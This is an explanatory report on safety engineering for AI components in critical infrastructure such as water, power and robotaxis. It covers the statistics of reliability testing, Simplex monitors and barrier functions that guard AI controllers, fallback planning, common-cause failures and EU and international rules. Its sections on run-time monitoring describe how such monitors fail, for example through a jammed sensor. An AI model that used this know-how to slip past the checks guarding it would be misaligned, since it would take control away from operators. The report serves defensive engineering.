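A long test without failures is good news, but it supports only a limited claim. If dangerous failures occur at a constant rate of λ per hour, the chance of seeing none in *n* hours is e^(−λn). The 95% upper bound is the rate at which a clean test would happen only 5% of the time:

e^(−λn) = 0.05, so λ ≈ 3/n

Medical researchers use the same rule for side effects. According to *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, if none of *n* patients has a particular side effect, the upper limit on its probability is 3/n. For a controller, the rule gives these test times:

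| Failure rate to rule out | Failure-free hours needed | Time with one unit | Time with 100 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 per thousand hours | 3,000 | 4 months | 30 hours |
| 1 per million hours | 3 million | 342 years | 3.4 years |
| 1 per billion hours | 3 billion | 342,000 years | 3,420 years |

A target of one dangerous failure per million hours is reasonable, because if 1,000 utilities ran the same controller for 30 years and it just met that target, they would have about 260 dangerous failures between them. A single failure during the test would raise the hours needed from 3 million to about 4.7 million. The calculation also assumes that the software and its conditions stay the same throughout, which is unlikely over 3.4 years, let alone 342.

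Littlewood and Strigini (1993) reached a similar conclusion in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* by calculating what an observer with no prior opinion of a program should expect after a failure-free test. After 1,000 hours without a failure, the program has only a 50% chance of running for another 1,000 hours without one, and a 10% chance of running for another 9,000. An observer who claims after such a test that the program will typically run for a million hours before failing must have more or less believed that before the test.

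*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers aircraft systems that are allowed to fail only once in a billion ten-hour flights. Testing one copy until its first expected failure would take about 1.14 million years, and testing 10,000 copies at once would still take 114 years.

Fixing faults as they appear does not solve the problem, because the faults that cause failures most often tend to appear first and the rest take longer and longer to find. Littlewood and Strigini describe a command and control system whose total testing time was 22 times its estimated average time between failures after 40 failures, and 70 times after 130. They also cite a study of large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

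Operators can also run two different models and act only when they agree. If each fails on one day in 1,000 and the failures are independent, both fail together on one day in a million. But models tend to do badly on the same days. For example, two models might fail only in heatwaves, which make up 1% of days, with each failing on a random tenth of those. Each would still fail on one day in 1,000 overall, but both would fail together on one day in 10,000, a hundred times as often as if their failures were independent. Littlewood and Strigini found that experiments with separately written programs showed a real gain in reliability, but much less than independence would give. Models trained on the same data may well have even more in common.

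Systems that rarely receive an input are a partial exception because, as Butler and Finelli point out, they can be much quicker to test than to use. A pump scheduler that makes one plan a day makes only 125,000 plans in 3 million hours. If a simulator needs a tenth of a second for each plan, the whole test takes about three and a half hours. The result depends on whether the simulated days resemble real ones, which the test cannot establish. This approach also doesn't save time for a controller that acts many times a second, if each action takes as long to test as to perform.

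Both papers are about conventional software, but the arithmetic applies equally to neural networks, which engineers cannot check by reading them.

### A simple monitor around a complex controller

Nobody can show that a complex controller is safe enough by itself, so engineers can instead make safety depend on something much simpler. The best-known design for this is the Simplex architecture, which the computer scientist Lui Sha and colleagues developed in the 1990s. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) describes its three parts: a high-performance controller that nobody has proved safe, a simple safe controller, and a monitor that switches control between them. Engineers first used it to try out new controllers on hazardous equipment, and it suits AI components because it doesn't require the high-performance controller to be proved safe.

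Take a small tank at the water company's treatment works, which fills much faster than the town's main tank. The water must stay below 5.0 metres. With the inlet fully open it rises 0.3 metres a minute, and shutting the inlet takes two minutes. In the worst case the water keeps rising at the full rate until the inlet has closed, so the monitor must act by:

5.0 − (0.3 × 2) = 4.4 metres

The monitor lets the AI component's commands through while the water is below 4.4 metres. At 4.4 metres, it blocks them and hands control to the backup, which shuts the inlet. A real monitor needs extra margin. If it reads the level every 30 seconds, the water can rise 15 centimetres between readings. If the sensor may also be off by 5 centimetres, the trip level has to come down to 4.2 metres. The monitor doesn't depend on how the AI component works, and engineers can check every line of the monitor's program.

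The backup must also be able to return the process to its target from whatever state the AI component has left it in. Control engineers call the set of states from which a controller can do this the region of attraction. In this design, the monitor must hand over while the process is in a part of that region from which recovery breaks no safety limit. For the tank, this means handing over before the level reaches 4.4 metres.

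A control barrier function is a more gradual form of protection, which slows the process down as it nears a limit. Engineers define a quantity *h* that is positive when the process is safe and zero at the limit. For the tank, *h* is 5.0 minus the level. The AI component may issue any command that satisfies:

dh/dt ≥ −αh, where α is a positive constant

The maximum speed at which the process may approach the limit is proportional to the distance left, so the process slows down and never crosses it. With α set at 0.5 per minute, the water may rise by up to 0.5 metres a minute at a level of 4.0 metres, which does not restrict the AI component. At 4.4 metres the permitted rise is 0.3 metres a minute, and at 4.8 metres it is 0.1. If the AI component's command would raise the water faster than this, a filter replaces it with the nearest permitted command. This version assumes that the inlet responds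 at once. With a two-minute delay, *h* would have to account for the water still to come.

*AI Risks to Critical Infrastructure* describes a similar protection in nuclear plants. In the 1990s, digital replacements for analogue safety equipment contained too much code for anyone to prove correct, so for some very high-impact systems, engineers wrapped the complex device in a simple logic device that they could test completely. *Design for Validation*, a NASA paper, recommends designing a system from the start so that engineers can rigorously validate it.

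### Results and limits of run-time protection

Most published results come from robots and vehicles. In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) used a Simplex design for a mobile robot following a path. The design kept the robot safe from injected faults and from a controller that had learned by imitating examples. In Lu's mobile-network test and Subrahmanyam and Choudhary's grid-restoration test, the programs that blocked language models' bad proposals also acted as external checks, though neither was a full Simplex system.

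According to Jäger and colleagues, a main drawback of a Simplex system is that it can give the AI component only as much freedom as engineers can prove the backup can handle. If they could prove the tank safe only up to 3.5 metres, the company could not use the capacity above that level. TR 5469 warns that overly tight limits can make an AI component behave just like the limiter, which leaves no reason to use AI.

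Safety filters can cause chattering, or rapid switching back and forth. Simplex designs also need a precaution against this. If the tank's monitor returned control to the AI component as soon as the level fell below 4.4 metres, the component might refill the tank at once, and the valve would keep opening and closing. The company could require the level to fall to 3.5 metres before the monitor returns control.

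Most monitors also check only whether the next action is safe. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) argues that a vehicle can obey every immediate safety rule and still become unable to complete its journey. A pump controller could likewise keep the main tank within its limits all night but leave it too low for the morning peak. To prevent this, the monitor would need a limit that changes with the time of day, and each such rule would make it a little more complicated.

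The monitor fails when the sensor reading is wrong. If the level sensor in the small tank jams at 3.6 metres with the inlet open, the monitor receives a safe reading and does nothing, and the water reaches 5.0 metres in four minutes and 40 seconds. The monitor could catch this fault by checking whether the reading changes, because a minute without movement while the inlet is fully open means something is wrong. If the monitor then started the shutdown, the water would stop at about 4.5 metres. A sensor that drifts slowly would pass this check, so the tank also needs a second instrument that works in a different way.

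### Independent safety systems

The small tank also needs a safety instrumented system, such as a float switch like the main tank's. Suppose the AI component would overfill the small tank ten times a year if nothing stopped it, and the monitor and float switch each fail to stop one overfill in 100. If those failures are independent, the tank overflows about once in 1,000 years. If both devices depend on the same level sensor and a jam disables them both, the tank could overflow once in ten years.

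Engineers can also test simple devices, such as a float switch, thoroughly. By the 3/n rule, about 300 successful trips in a row would show with 95% confidence that the switch fails no more than once in 100 trips. Somebody lifting the float once a minute could do this in five hours. Silt or rust could still jam the switch later, so the company has to repeat some of the tests regularly.

If a new model gives commands that would overfill the tank 100 times a year instead of ten if nothing stopped them, overflows become ten times as frequent, even though the monitor and the switch work exactly as before. The company should therefore count how often its protection acts and treat a rise as a fault in the AI component, even if no water has spilled. It should also avoid removing old protection just because the new system seems good. Uber did this when it switched off the built-in emergency braking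 of the Volvo that crashed in Tempe.

### One-way data transfer

An AI component that only gives advice needs data from the plant but does not need to send anything back. When the data goes to a business network, CISA recommends sending it one way, through a buffer where staff can audit it. The strictest version is a data diode, a device with a transmitter on the plant's side and only a receiver on the other. No signal can travel back through it, so somebody who breaks into the AI system cannot use this link to reach the plant's equipment.

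With one-way transfer, the advice can still be wrong, and an intruder who alters a recommendation can still cause harm if an operator follows it. The sender also gets no confirmation that a message arrived, so the receiving software has to detect gaps in the data.

In closed-loop use, the model's output must reach the equipment. The company could run the model on a computer inside the OT network and bring in each new version on a drive that staff have checked. Or it could allow a return path that carries only a single number, such as the target level for the main tank, and have the PLC reject anything outside 3 to 4.5 metres. An intruder could still choose the most harmful target within that range but could not send any other command.

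### Change control

Change control means nobody alters a system without a recorded reason, a test and an approval. It matters more for AI components than for most equipment because test results apply only to one version of a model in one setting. If a vendor updates its model every month, no version runs for more than about 730 hours at one site. By the 3/n rule, 730 hours without a failure rule out only failure rates above about one every ten days.

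Repairs need as much care as upgrades. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a bad fix can introduce a new fault, that there is no limit to how much worse this can make the system, and that only another long run without failures can show that the fix was sound. Engineers in other fields reduce this risk by changing one part at a time. That is hard with a neural network, because retraining may change all its parameters at once.

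Changes to the plant, such as a new pump, a recalibrated sensor or a section of tank closed for repairs, can also take the component outside its validated conditions, even if its software stays the same. For each change, the company could record what changed and who approved it, rerun a fixed set of tests on the old and new arrangements, and keep the old version ready to restore.

If a vendor releases a security update for a flaw that attackers are already using, testing it for weeks leaves the plant exposed, but installing it untested could disrupt operations. An operator with a good fallback can avoid this choice by running the plant on conventional controls until the tests are finished.

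### Returning to conventional automation

CISA advises operators to set thresholds for returning to non-AI systems and to make sure their safety and incident plans include ways to bypass or replace an AI component. Some triggers must work automatically, such as a level above the trip point or ten seconds without a new command. Others can wait for a person, so if the demand forecast has been 8% wrong all week, an engineer can decide on Monday whether to switch it off.

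The old controller has to be ready to take over from the AI. It should run on a separate computer, since an attack or a power failure could otherwise disable both. It also has to start from the pumps' actual state, because a controller that assumes they are all off may switch several on or off at once and send a damaging surge through the pipes. The best check is to use it regularly, for example by running the pumps on it one day a month, so that the company finds a dead battery or an out-of-date setting before an emergency.

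Years of successful AI control can make the fallback harder to use. If the AI component manages the main tank so well that the company lets the level fall to 2 metres every evening, the old controller may have to take over with less water than it was designed for. The company may also have postponed buying a third pump because two were enough under AI control. It can avoid these problems by restricting the AI component to conditions that the old controller could also manage, but it would lose some of the savings. Where the only fallback is manual operation, a utility also needs enough trained staff.

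For many processes, stopping is safe only for a limited time. The town's main tank holds 400 cubic metres when the water is 4 metres deep. If every pump feeding it stops at that level, the water lasts about 13 hours at 30 cubic metres an hour. A power grid has no such reserve. As in the earlier frequency example, automatic equipment may start disconnecting customers two seconds after a large power station is lost. A grid's fallback therefore has to be running already, and it has to keep the system working at lower efficiency instead of switching it off. Sheh and Stanley give the example of optimisers that degrade gracefully and alert their supervisors.

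Run-time protection is also weaker where every option does some harm. Closing a tank's inlet by mistake only interrupts pumping for a few minutes, but a backup that disconnects part of a city to save the rest of the grid does serious harm each time it acts unnecessarily. Its designers therefore cannot simply set a cautious threshold and accept the false alarms.

### What functional-safety standards say about AI

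The main international standard for electronic safety systems is IEC 61508, from the International Electrotechnical Commission. It grades safety functions by safety integrity level (SIL), from 1 to 4. Even SIL 2, the second-lowest level, requires a continuously operating function to average less than one dangerous failure per million hours. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that the standard recommends statistical testing, most strongly at SIL 4, but also recognises that very high reliability is very difficult to demonstrate this way. The standard therefore relies heavily on how engineers specify, write and check the software, but a neural network has no written specification of the usual kind to check against.

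ISO/IEC TR 5469 was an attempt to fill this gap. It is a technical report, so it offers guidance and sets no requirements. It sorts AI technology into three classes. Engineers can develop and review Class I technology under existing safety standards. Class II needs additional methods. For Class III, nobody yet knows a set of methods that would reduce the risk enough. The report expects deep-learning models to fall into Class II or III. It also grades AI by its role:

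| Usage level | Role of the AI | Example for the tank | Learning in service? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Part of the safety system | Deciding when to cut off the pump | No |
| B | A tool for developing the safety system | Helping engineers write the cut-off program | No |
| C | Outside the safety function but able to affect it indirectly | Running the pump, and so changing how often the cut-off has to act | No |
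| D | Separated so that it cannot affect the safety function | Forecasting demand on an isolated computer | Possible |

According to the report, there are no known adequate methods for Class III technology at levels A to C. At level D, engineers can apply existing standards to any class of technology because safety does not depend on the AI. Level C is difficult for utilities because it excludes a pump controller that retrains itself on live data, even though the controller has no safety function. To use one, the company would have to separate and limit it well enough to justify level D, which gives operators a practical reason to build the monitors and independent switches described above.

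The third edition of IEC 61508 is expected in early 2027, according to The 61508 Association's *Standards Development*, and the 2010 edition remains current until then. IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2026) lists voting on the new edition's first part as closed on November 13, 2026. That part clarifies how AI fits within its scope but mostly refers to other documents for details. According to the draft scope in BSI's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems*, the first part applies to Class I software, and to Class II only together with a new specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440. BSI's draft scope for the software part also mentions Class III but doesn't make clear what a developer would have to do.

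TS 22440 is the successor to TR 5469 and, unlike it, will contain requirements. DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, the German listing for the first part, says it will cover AI inside safety functions, conventional safety functions that guard an AI system, and AI tools for developing safety functions. The specification is not finished, and the comment period on the draft of its third part, which gives worked examples, closed in April 2026, according to ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*. For now, a utility has a much clearer route to a certified safety function if it keeps AI out of that function and uses conventional equipment to guard whatever the AI controls.

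## How one failure spreads to other sites and sectors

A water company can set limits on its own pump controller and keep a backup, but 50 other towns may use the same controller, and all of them may draw power from the same grid. A failure can therefore spread by two routes. One is a shared cause, where many operators use the same model, vendor or cloud service and a single fault reaches all of them. The other is physical dependence, where one service stops because it needs another that has stopped. Mobile networks need electricity, for example, and the people and software that control a power grid need communications.

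### The arithmetic of shared causes

Suppose that two towns each have a pump controller that fails on 1% of days. If the failures are independent, both controllers fail on the same day with a probability of 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, or about once in 27 years. Now suppose that 10% of each controller's failures come from something that affects both, such as a bad update. Engineers usually call this share β and add the shared failures to the coincidences:

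P(both fail) = ((1 − β) × p)² + β × p = (0.9 × 0.01)² + 0.1 × 0.01 ≈ 0.0011

That is about eleven times the figure for independent failures, or about one double failure every two and a half years. Shared causes produce a tenth of each controller's failures but more than nine-tenths of the double failures, so buying more copies helps very little. A third controller with the same weakness would lower the chance of all three failing together only to 0.00100, from 0.00108 for two, while an independent third controller would make it a hundred times smaller.

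The 10% figure is only an example. Shared failures are too rare for most operators to measure, and there appear to be no published estimates of β for AI components in infrastructure. Buying from different vendors does not reduce β to zero, since different models can still fail in the same heatwave.

Across 50 towns, failures average one every two days whether or not they share a cause, but a shared cause makes them happen together. If the failures are independent, ten or more towns would fail on the same day less than once in ten million years. If 10% of each town's failures come from a cause that hits every town at once, all 50 fail together about once every three years. Neighbouring towns can lend engineers and water tankers when one or two places are in trouble, but they can't when all 50 are.

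### The CrowdStrike update

A real shared failure on a much larger scale happened on July 19, 2024, though the fault was in conventional software, not an AI model. The security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty configuration file to its program on customers' Windows computers, which crashed and could not restart normally. Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million machines crashed, less than 1% of all Windows computers. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, and hospitals, banks and broadcasters also lost systems. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but staff had to repair many machines one at a time, which took days. Even customers who had chosen to stay a version behind received the file, because that setting did not cover this kind of update.

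An AI vendor that updates every customer's model at once takes the same risk, but an AI failure would probably look different. A crashed computer is obvious within minutes, whereas a faulty forecasting model keeps producing plausible numbers, so the fault could last much longer. The failures might also be more spread out, because a flawed model might go wrong only at sites with old pumps or on very cold days, while the CrowdStrike file crashed almost any Windows machine that loaded it. Many OT systems do not accept automatic updates from the internet, and if an AI component only gives advice, the plant can run without it. Recovery could be easier as well, since a vendor can restore an earlier version of a cloud model for every customer at once, although this would not reverse physical effects such as a tank the faulty version had emptied.

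### Physical dependence

Failures can also spread through the equipment itself. Suppose three power lines each carry 80 megawatts and can carry 100. If one trips, its load moves to the other two, which then carry 120 each and trip as well. If each line had been carrying only 60 megawatts, the remaining two would carry 90, and the failure would stop there. An AI optimiser that saves money by loading lines more heavily could use up this spare capacity, so its operator has to set a fixed minimum.

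Sectors can delay one another's recovery. If mobile masts have four hours of battery power and repair crews need six hours to restore electricity, the crews lose phone service two hours before they would have finished, which delays the repair further. AI adds another circular dependency. Pendleton and colleagues point out that infrastructure increasingly needs AI, while AI needs data centres, which need power, water and telecommunications. A grid operator whose forecasting model runs in a distant data centre could lose access to it during a blackout, when conditions are hardest to predict by hand.

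### The San Francisco power cut

Both routes played a part in San Francisco on Saturday, December 20, 2025. A fire at a PG&E substation cut power to nearly a third of the city. Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025) reported that 130,000 customers were affected at one point. The outage knocked out traffic signals and mobile networks, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025).

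Waymo, the driverless taxi service owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet, had 829 cars operating in the affected area at some point between noon and 11 p.m. Its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where each vehicle stops and takes its turn. Sometimes a car also sends a remote worker a request to confirm that it is safe to go, and waits for an answer. Waymo adopted these checks as a precaution when its fleet was smaller, according to its *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025).

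Most of the times below come from two filings to California's utilities regulator. One is from Waymo (2026). The other is SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), which was also submitted on behalf of the city's police, fire and emergency departments.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| Noon | Some traffic signals are already out; Waymo's cars have no notable trouble with them |
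| 2:20 p.m. | Firefighters reach the substation and have to move a Waymo car that is blocking traffic |
| 3:00 p.m. | Waymo starts recalling cars because its own facilities have lost power |
| 5:00 p.m. | Requests for confirmation rise well above normal, and answers slow down |
| 5:28 p.m. | City staff call Waymo about a disabled car that has stopped an ambulance |
| 5:55 p.m. | Waymo suspends its ride service |
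| 6:00 to 8:00 p.m. | The city receives more reports of problem cars than at any other time that day |

Waymo's cars successfully crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals that day. They also stopped 1,593 times for two minutes or longer, unable to proceed without outside help. In more than 96% of these stops the car ended up driving on by itself, and in the rest staff or emergency workers had to retrieve it. SFCTA, the county transportation authority, counted at least 63 retrievals. It also wrote that over 1,500 robotaxis stalled, but it seems to have counted stops as cars. Waymo cautions that some stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion.

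The city counted 42 incidents between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. It considers this an undercount because its staff had more urgent work than filing reports. In seven incidents, cars blocked public transport, and one transit vehicle was delayed by 41 minutes. One ambulance arrived 40 minutes late. Emergency dispatchers, who were already taking about 40% more calls than usual, rang Waymo's hotline 31 times and spent more than two and a half hours on those calls, mostly on hold.

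A modest overload can create a long queue. Suppose that 20 remote workers each answer one request a minute. If the cars send 15 requests a minute, they seldom wait long. If they send 25, the queue grows by five a minute. After half an hour 150 cars are waiting, and the last to join will wait seven and a half minutes. A waiting car sends no new requests, which eventually limits the queue, but it may be holding up other traffic. Stanford CIS noted that some robotaxis were blocking other robotaxis, so staff might have had to free them in a particular order, which would be difficult if the system treats each car separately.

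At a city hearing in March 2026, Waymo declined to disclose its ratio of remote workers to cars or how long the disabled cars had obstructed traffic. Whatever the ratio, a remote team of any practical size relies on most cars not needing help at the same moment. Because every car followed the same cautious policy, the blackout sent them all into the same queue for help at once. The hotline had already had problems in June 2025, when dispatchers called it five times during another emergency without getting an effective response.

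Waymo apologised at the hearing, and KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* quotes one of its representatives as saying "we did not perform well". The company now gets an automatic alert when requests about dark signals suddenly rise. It can also mark a region as blacked out, which gives the cars the reason for the dark signals and reduces requests. It has given hotline staff more training and introduced a system for dealing with the most urgent problems first.

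Marking a region probably helps more than the other changes, because it cuts the number of requests instead of managing the queue. It also reduces human checks and creates a new shared cause of failure, since a region marked by mistake would affect every car there at once. There appears to be no public record of how the changes perform in a similar-sized blackout. Philip Koopman, an expert on autonomous vehicles quoted in Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), wants regulators to demand proof that the cars would cope with an earthquake, which could cut power, phones and roads together.

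### Fleet stoppages in 2026

More than 100 robotaxis from the Chinese technology company Baidu's Apollo Go service stopped in Wuhan on the evening of March 31, 2026. *Over 100 Self-Driving Robotaxis Stop Working Simultaneously* (Spooky, 2026) cites the city's traffic police for the number of cars and reports that some passengers were stuck for up to 90 minutes. So many cars from one service stopping together suggests a shared cause. But the article gives no explanation and appeared on a website devoted to curiosities, so it is much weaker evidence than the San Francisco filings.

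San Francisco had two more disruptions. *Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4* (Popa, 2026) reported that Waymo cars ran out of charge and blocked traffic over the holiday. On November 18, heavy rain flooded streets in the Bay Area. Waymo had tracked the storm and reduced its fleet beforehand, and it paused the service at around 11 a.m. At least two cars still got stuck, according to The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026*. Withdrawing cars early probably helped, but a substation fire doesn't give the hours of warning that a storm does.

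The number of cars that one fault could stop is growing. By August 2026 Waymo was expanding to 15 US cities, according to The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026). A faulty software update could affect all of them, whereas a local blackout affects only one.

### Forecasts of wider cascades

In San Francisco, AI spread a power grid failure to the roads and then to the emergency services. Some researchers expect that AI could also start such cascades. Sharma and Pursiainen argue that a small AI fault could spread far beyond its origin, especially through electricity and communications, because many other services depend on them. This follows from how infrastructure is connected, but they offer no data on how often it would happen. There appears to be no public case of an AI component failing at one power or water utility and causing failures at others.

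In a Carnegie study published on December 3, 2026, after a year of research, Pendleton and colleagues warn mainly about growing dependence on AI. In a 2024 paper, they warned about relying on a handful of huge cloud companies, and they say several large outages since then have shown the danger. They see AI concentrating in a few private companies in much the same way. They also compare its adoption with the 1990s, when utilities began connecting their systems to the internet, and note that utilities have struggled with cyber threats ever since. They want safeguards now, before AI is so deeply embedded that removing it or fixing problems becomes prohibitively expensive.

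The cloud outages have happened, and utilities have long struggled with internet security, but the claim that AI will follow the same path is a forecast. It is plausible because industrial equipment is slow to replace, but nobody can yet say how severe an AI-driven cascade would be. Kolasky, one of the study's three authors, acknowledges in a separate article, *From Code to Concrete*, that the possible consequences of failures in digital infrastructure are not well understood, and calls for stress tests to find out. ARI (2026), a US advocacy group, goes further, arguing that the government should designate the AI sector itself as critical infrastructure.

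### How long operators could run by hand

If a shared fault disables the automation at many sites, each may have to run by hand for days, because outside help will be scarce. The SANS Institute, which sells cybersecurity training, surveyed 696 industrial security practitioners about their ability to do this and published the results on November 10, 2026. Only 15% said they were fully able to run their critical operations safely by hand for more than 48 hours. Another 34% thought they were partly able to, and 40% did not know, according to Zorz (2026), in *CISOs say OT will survive a cyberattack*.

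SANS also surveyed senior security executives. All who answered expected production to continue if an attack fully compromised their company's office IT, and 62% expected to rely temporarily on manual controls. Hinton (2026) notes in *Could The Plant Run By Hand After A Cyberattack?* that the two groups answered different questions and that SANS did not disclose how many executives took part. Seven vendors sponsored the survey, and several of them sell monitoring tools for industrial networks. Even so, the executives' confidence is hard to explain when 40% of practitioners don't know the answer to their own question. Only 29% of organisations test their resilience plans at least once a year, and 16% have never formally tested them.

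The 15% figure reflects a much harsher test than losing AI, because SANS defined manual mode as running without central SCADA or similar control. A water company that lost only its AI scheduler would still have its screens, alarms and ordinary controllers. The figure is more relevant to a fault that also takes down the conventional system, as a bad update from a company that supplies both might do. In an earlier SANS survey, 56% of organisations had a documented and practised plan for running in a reduced or manual capacity during a cyber incident. The two results are compatible because a plan may work for an afternoon but not for three days.

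### Remedies and their costs

Using different suppliers reduces β, and it can be worthwhile even if the second product is worse. Suppose that one town keeps its controller, which fails on 1% of days, and the other buys a different one that fails on 3%. If the two controllers share no causes of failure, both fail on 0.03% of days, compared with 0.11% for two copies of the better product. But at least one town now has a failure on about 4% of days instead of 2%, so the change is worthwhile only if the towns back each other up.

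Using several vendors means more contracts, more spare parts and more systems for staff to learn. Two vendors may also use the same base model or cloud service, so a buyer has to ask which ones each product depends on. Changing vendors is slow. In the SANS survey, 42% of respondents said that replacing their main automation vendor would take one to three years, 28% said three to five, and 6% said it would be impossible without rebuilding the facility. Only 10% said they could operate indefinitely if that vendor disappeared tomorrow. A utility that has long relied on one vendor might therefore do better to add others when its old equipment is due for replacement.

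Running a model on site keeps it working when the internet or a cloud service fails. But the utility has to buy and maintain the computers, provide backup power for them, and perhaps accept a smaller model. Running the model on site also doesn't protect against a flaw in the model, because every local copy has the same flaw.

Staged updates limit how many sites a bad version can reach. A vendor with 100 customers could update one site, wait a week, update ten more, wait another week and then update the rest. A fault as obvious as CrowdStrike's would stop at the first site. But if a fault appears at each site on only one day in 100, a week at one site has about a 7% chance of revealing it, and a week at ten sites about 50%. Both stages would miss winter-only faults if they ran in July. Most customers would also wait two weeks for improvements, including security fixes that some may need at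 once.

Keeping reserve staff is the most direct way to handle a surge in requests, and probably the most expensive. If an emergency multiplies requests by ten, a company with enough staff to answer them all would have nine-tenths of them idle on a normal day. It could instead train other employees to help in an emergency, or withdraw equipment early to reduce demand, as Waymo did before the November storm. San Francisco's agencies want emergency plans that grow with the fleet, and joint exercises to test them. That seems sensible, because 1,000 cars waiting for help could block far more streets than 100.

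Utilities also depend on a few experts. In the SANS survey, 68% of respondents said that losing one or two key employees would delay their response to an incident or put it at severe risk. A utility that wants a second person who can run the plant by hand must pay another salary and provide regular practice, since manual skills fade. Several small utilities could share such a person, but one person couldn't help them all if a shared fault hit them on the same day.

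## Laws, standards and guidance for operators

Very few laws specify how a utility must supervise, test or back up an AI component. The rules that bind operators in December 2026 are mostly laws on cybersecurity, grid reliability and water quality that apply whether or not a system contains AI. The EU has a law written for AI, but its duties for infrastructure do not start until December 2027. The most detailed guidance, including CISA's and the NSA's, is voluntary.

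| Rule or guidance | Binding? | Written for AI? | Whom it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Annex III, point 2 | From 2 December 2027 | Yes | AI vendors, and operators that governments have designated as critical |
| EU NIS2 Directive | Yes, through national laws | No | Mostly medium and large operators |
| NERC CIP standards | Yes | No | Owners and operators of the North American high-voltage grid |
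| Joint guidance led by CISA | No | Yes | Any operator of OT |
| NIST AI Risk Management Framework | No | Yes | Any organisation |
| Montana's Right to Compute Act | Yes | Yes | Anyone using AI to control critical infrastructure in the state |
| New York's 2026 order | Yes, for reporting only | Yes | Electric, gas and water utilities |

### Which infrastructure AI the EU counts as high-risk

The EU's AI Act puts its heaviest duties on systems that it classes as high-risk because their intended purpose is listed in Annex III. Point 2 of the annex covers AI used as a safety component in running critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. AI in railways and aircraft can instead be classed as high-risk through the EU's product-safety laws.

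Most of the AI that utilities use today would probably fall outside point 2. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a safety component has to protect the physical integrity of the infrastructure directly, for example by detecting a dangerous condition or triggering a safe stop. A system that only informs people or improves efficiency does not qualify. *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026), a summary by the law firm McCann FitzGerald, gives two examples from electricity. A demand forecast falls outside point 2 if other equipment handles the core safety functions, while an anomaly detector that monitors grid stability or shutdown procedures is covered.

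The Commission also reads point 2 as making AI high-risk only if the operator using it is a "critical entity", which a national government designates under a separate directive on resilience. An AI pressure monitor could therefore be high-risk at one water company but not at another. Vendors may not know which of their customers are critical entities, but the Commission says a designated operator can demand a compliant product in its contract without saying why.

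Adding a person to approve the output does not change a system's classification, because the Commission classifies systems by their purpose and treats human oversight as a duty for those that are high-risk. But the traffic examples are hard to reconcile with this. A system that adjusts traffic lights is high-risk, while one that analyses traffic and "does not directly trigger changes" is not. A tool such as Google's Green Light, which recommends timings for engineers to apply, would probably not be high-risk, even though its advice can lead to changes in the same lights.

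The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI* (2026) are also unclear about what counts as a safety component. They list systems that detect worn parts as possible safety components, but exclude predictive maintenance for roads because other safeguards exist. A backup generally counts against classifying a system as high-risk, so an independent cut-off switch might take an AI controller out of that category. The guidelines state that they are not binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

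### What the AI Act will require

The Act's main duties match the three weaknesses of AI components fairly closely. Most of these duties fall on the vendor, which the Act calls the provider.

- **Data (Article 10).** Training and test data must be relevant, representative enough for the purpose and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. They must also reflect the place where the system will work. A vendor that trained a model only on clear reservoir water could not easily justify selling it for a muddy river.
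- **Human oversight (Article 14).** The vendor must design the system so that people can understand its limits, override it and bring it to a safe stop.
- **Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity (Article 15).** The vendor must state the system's accuracy in its instructions and make it resilient to faults. It must also protect the system against data poisoning and adversarial inputs where these are a risk.
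- **The operator's own duties (Article 26).** The utility must follow the instructions and give oversight to people with enough training and authority. It must check that any input data it controls suits the purpose, and keep logs for at least six months. If the system becomes dangerous, it must stop using it and tell the vendor.

Article 14 also requires vendors to help users stay aware of automation bias, but awareness alone is a weak remedy. Skitka's students received a similar warning about their aid but still followed most of its false instructions. A vendor could meet this requirement with a paragraph in the manual, and operators might still miss just as many errors.

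Article 15 gives no figure for acceptable accuracy. The EU expected technical standards to fill in such details, but the standards were not ready in time. Vendors of infrastructure AI assess their own compliance, without an outside auditor. Companies that breach these duties can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, with lower caps for small companies.

The high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending regulation, moved the date for Annex III systems to 2 December 2027. The law firm Cooley attributes the delay mainly to the lack of standards against which companies could prove compliance.

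Older systems may stay exempt for much longer. A vendor that lawfully sells one unit of a model before the deadline can keep selling that model afterwards without meeting the new duties, as long as the design does not change significantly. A utility that buys a controller in 2029 could therefore receive a product that never had to comply, so it should ask when the model first went on sale.

Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. Cooley presents this as an extended deadline for all public-sector AI. McCann FitzGerald treats it as a limit on the exemption for older systems, which fits the Act's transitional rules better. Many European waterworks belong to local governments, so they need legal advice on whether they count as public authorities.

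### How NIS2 overlaps with the AI Act

The AI Act mostly regulates the product, whereas NIS2, the EU's main cybersecurity directive, regulates the organisation that runs the infrastructure. NIS2 covers energy, transport, drinking water, waste water and digital infrastructure, and generally applies to operators with at least 50 staff or more than €10 million in turnover. It also covers all designated critical entities of any size. If the Commission's reading is right, any operator whose AI is high-risk under point 2 must therefore also follow NIS2.

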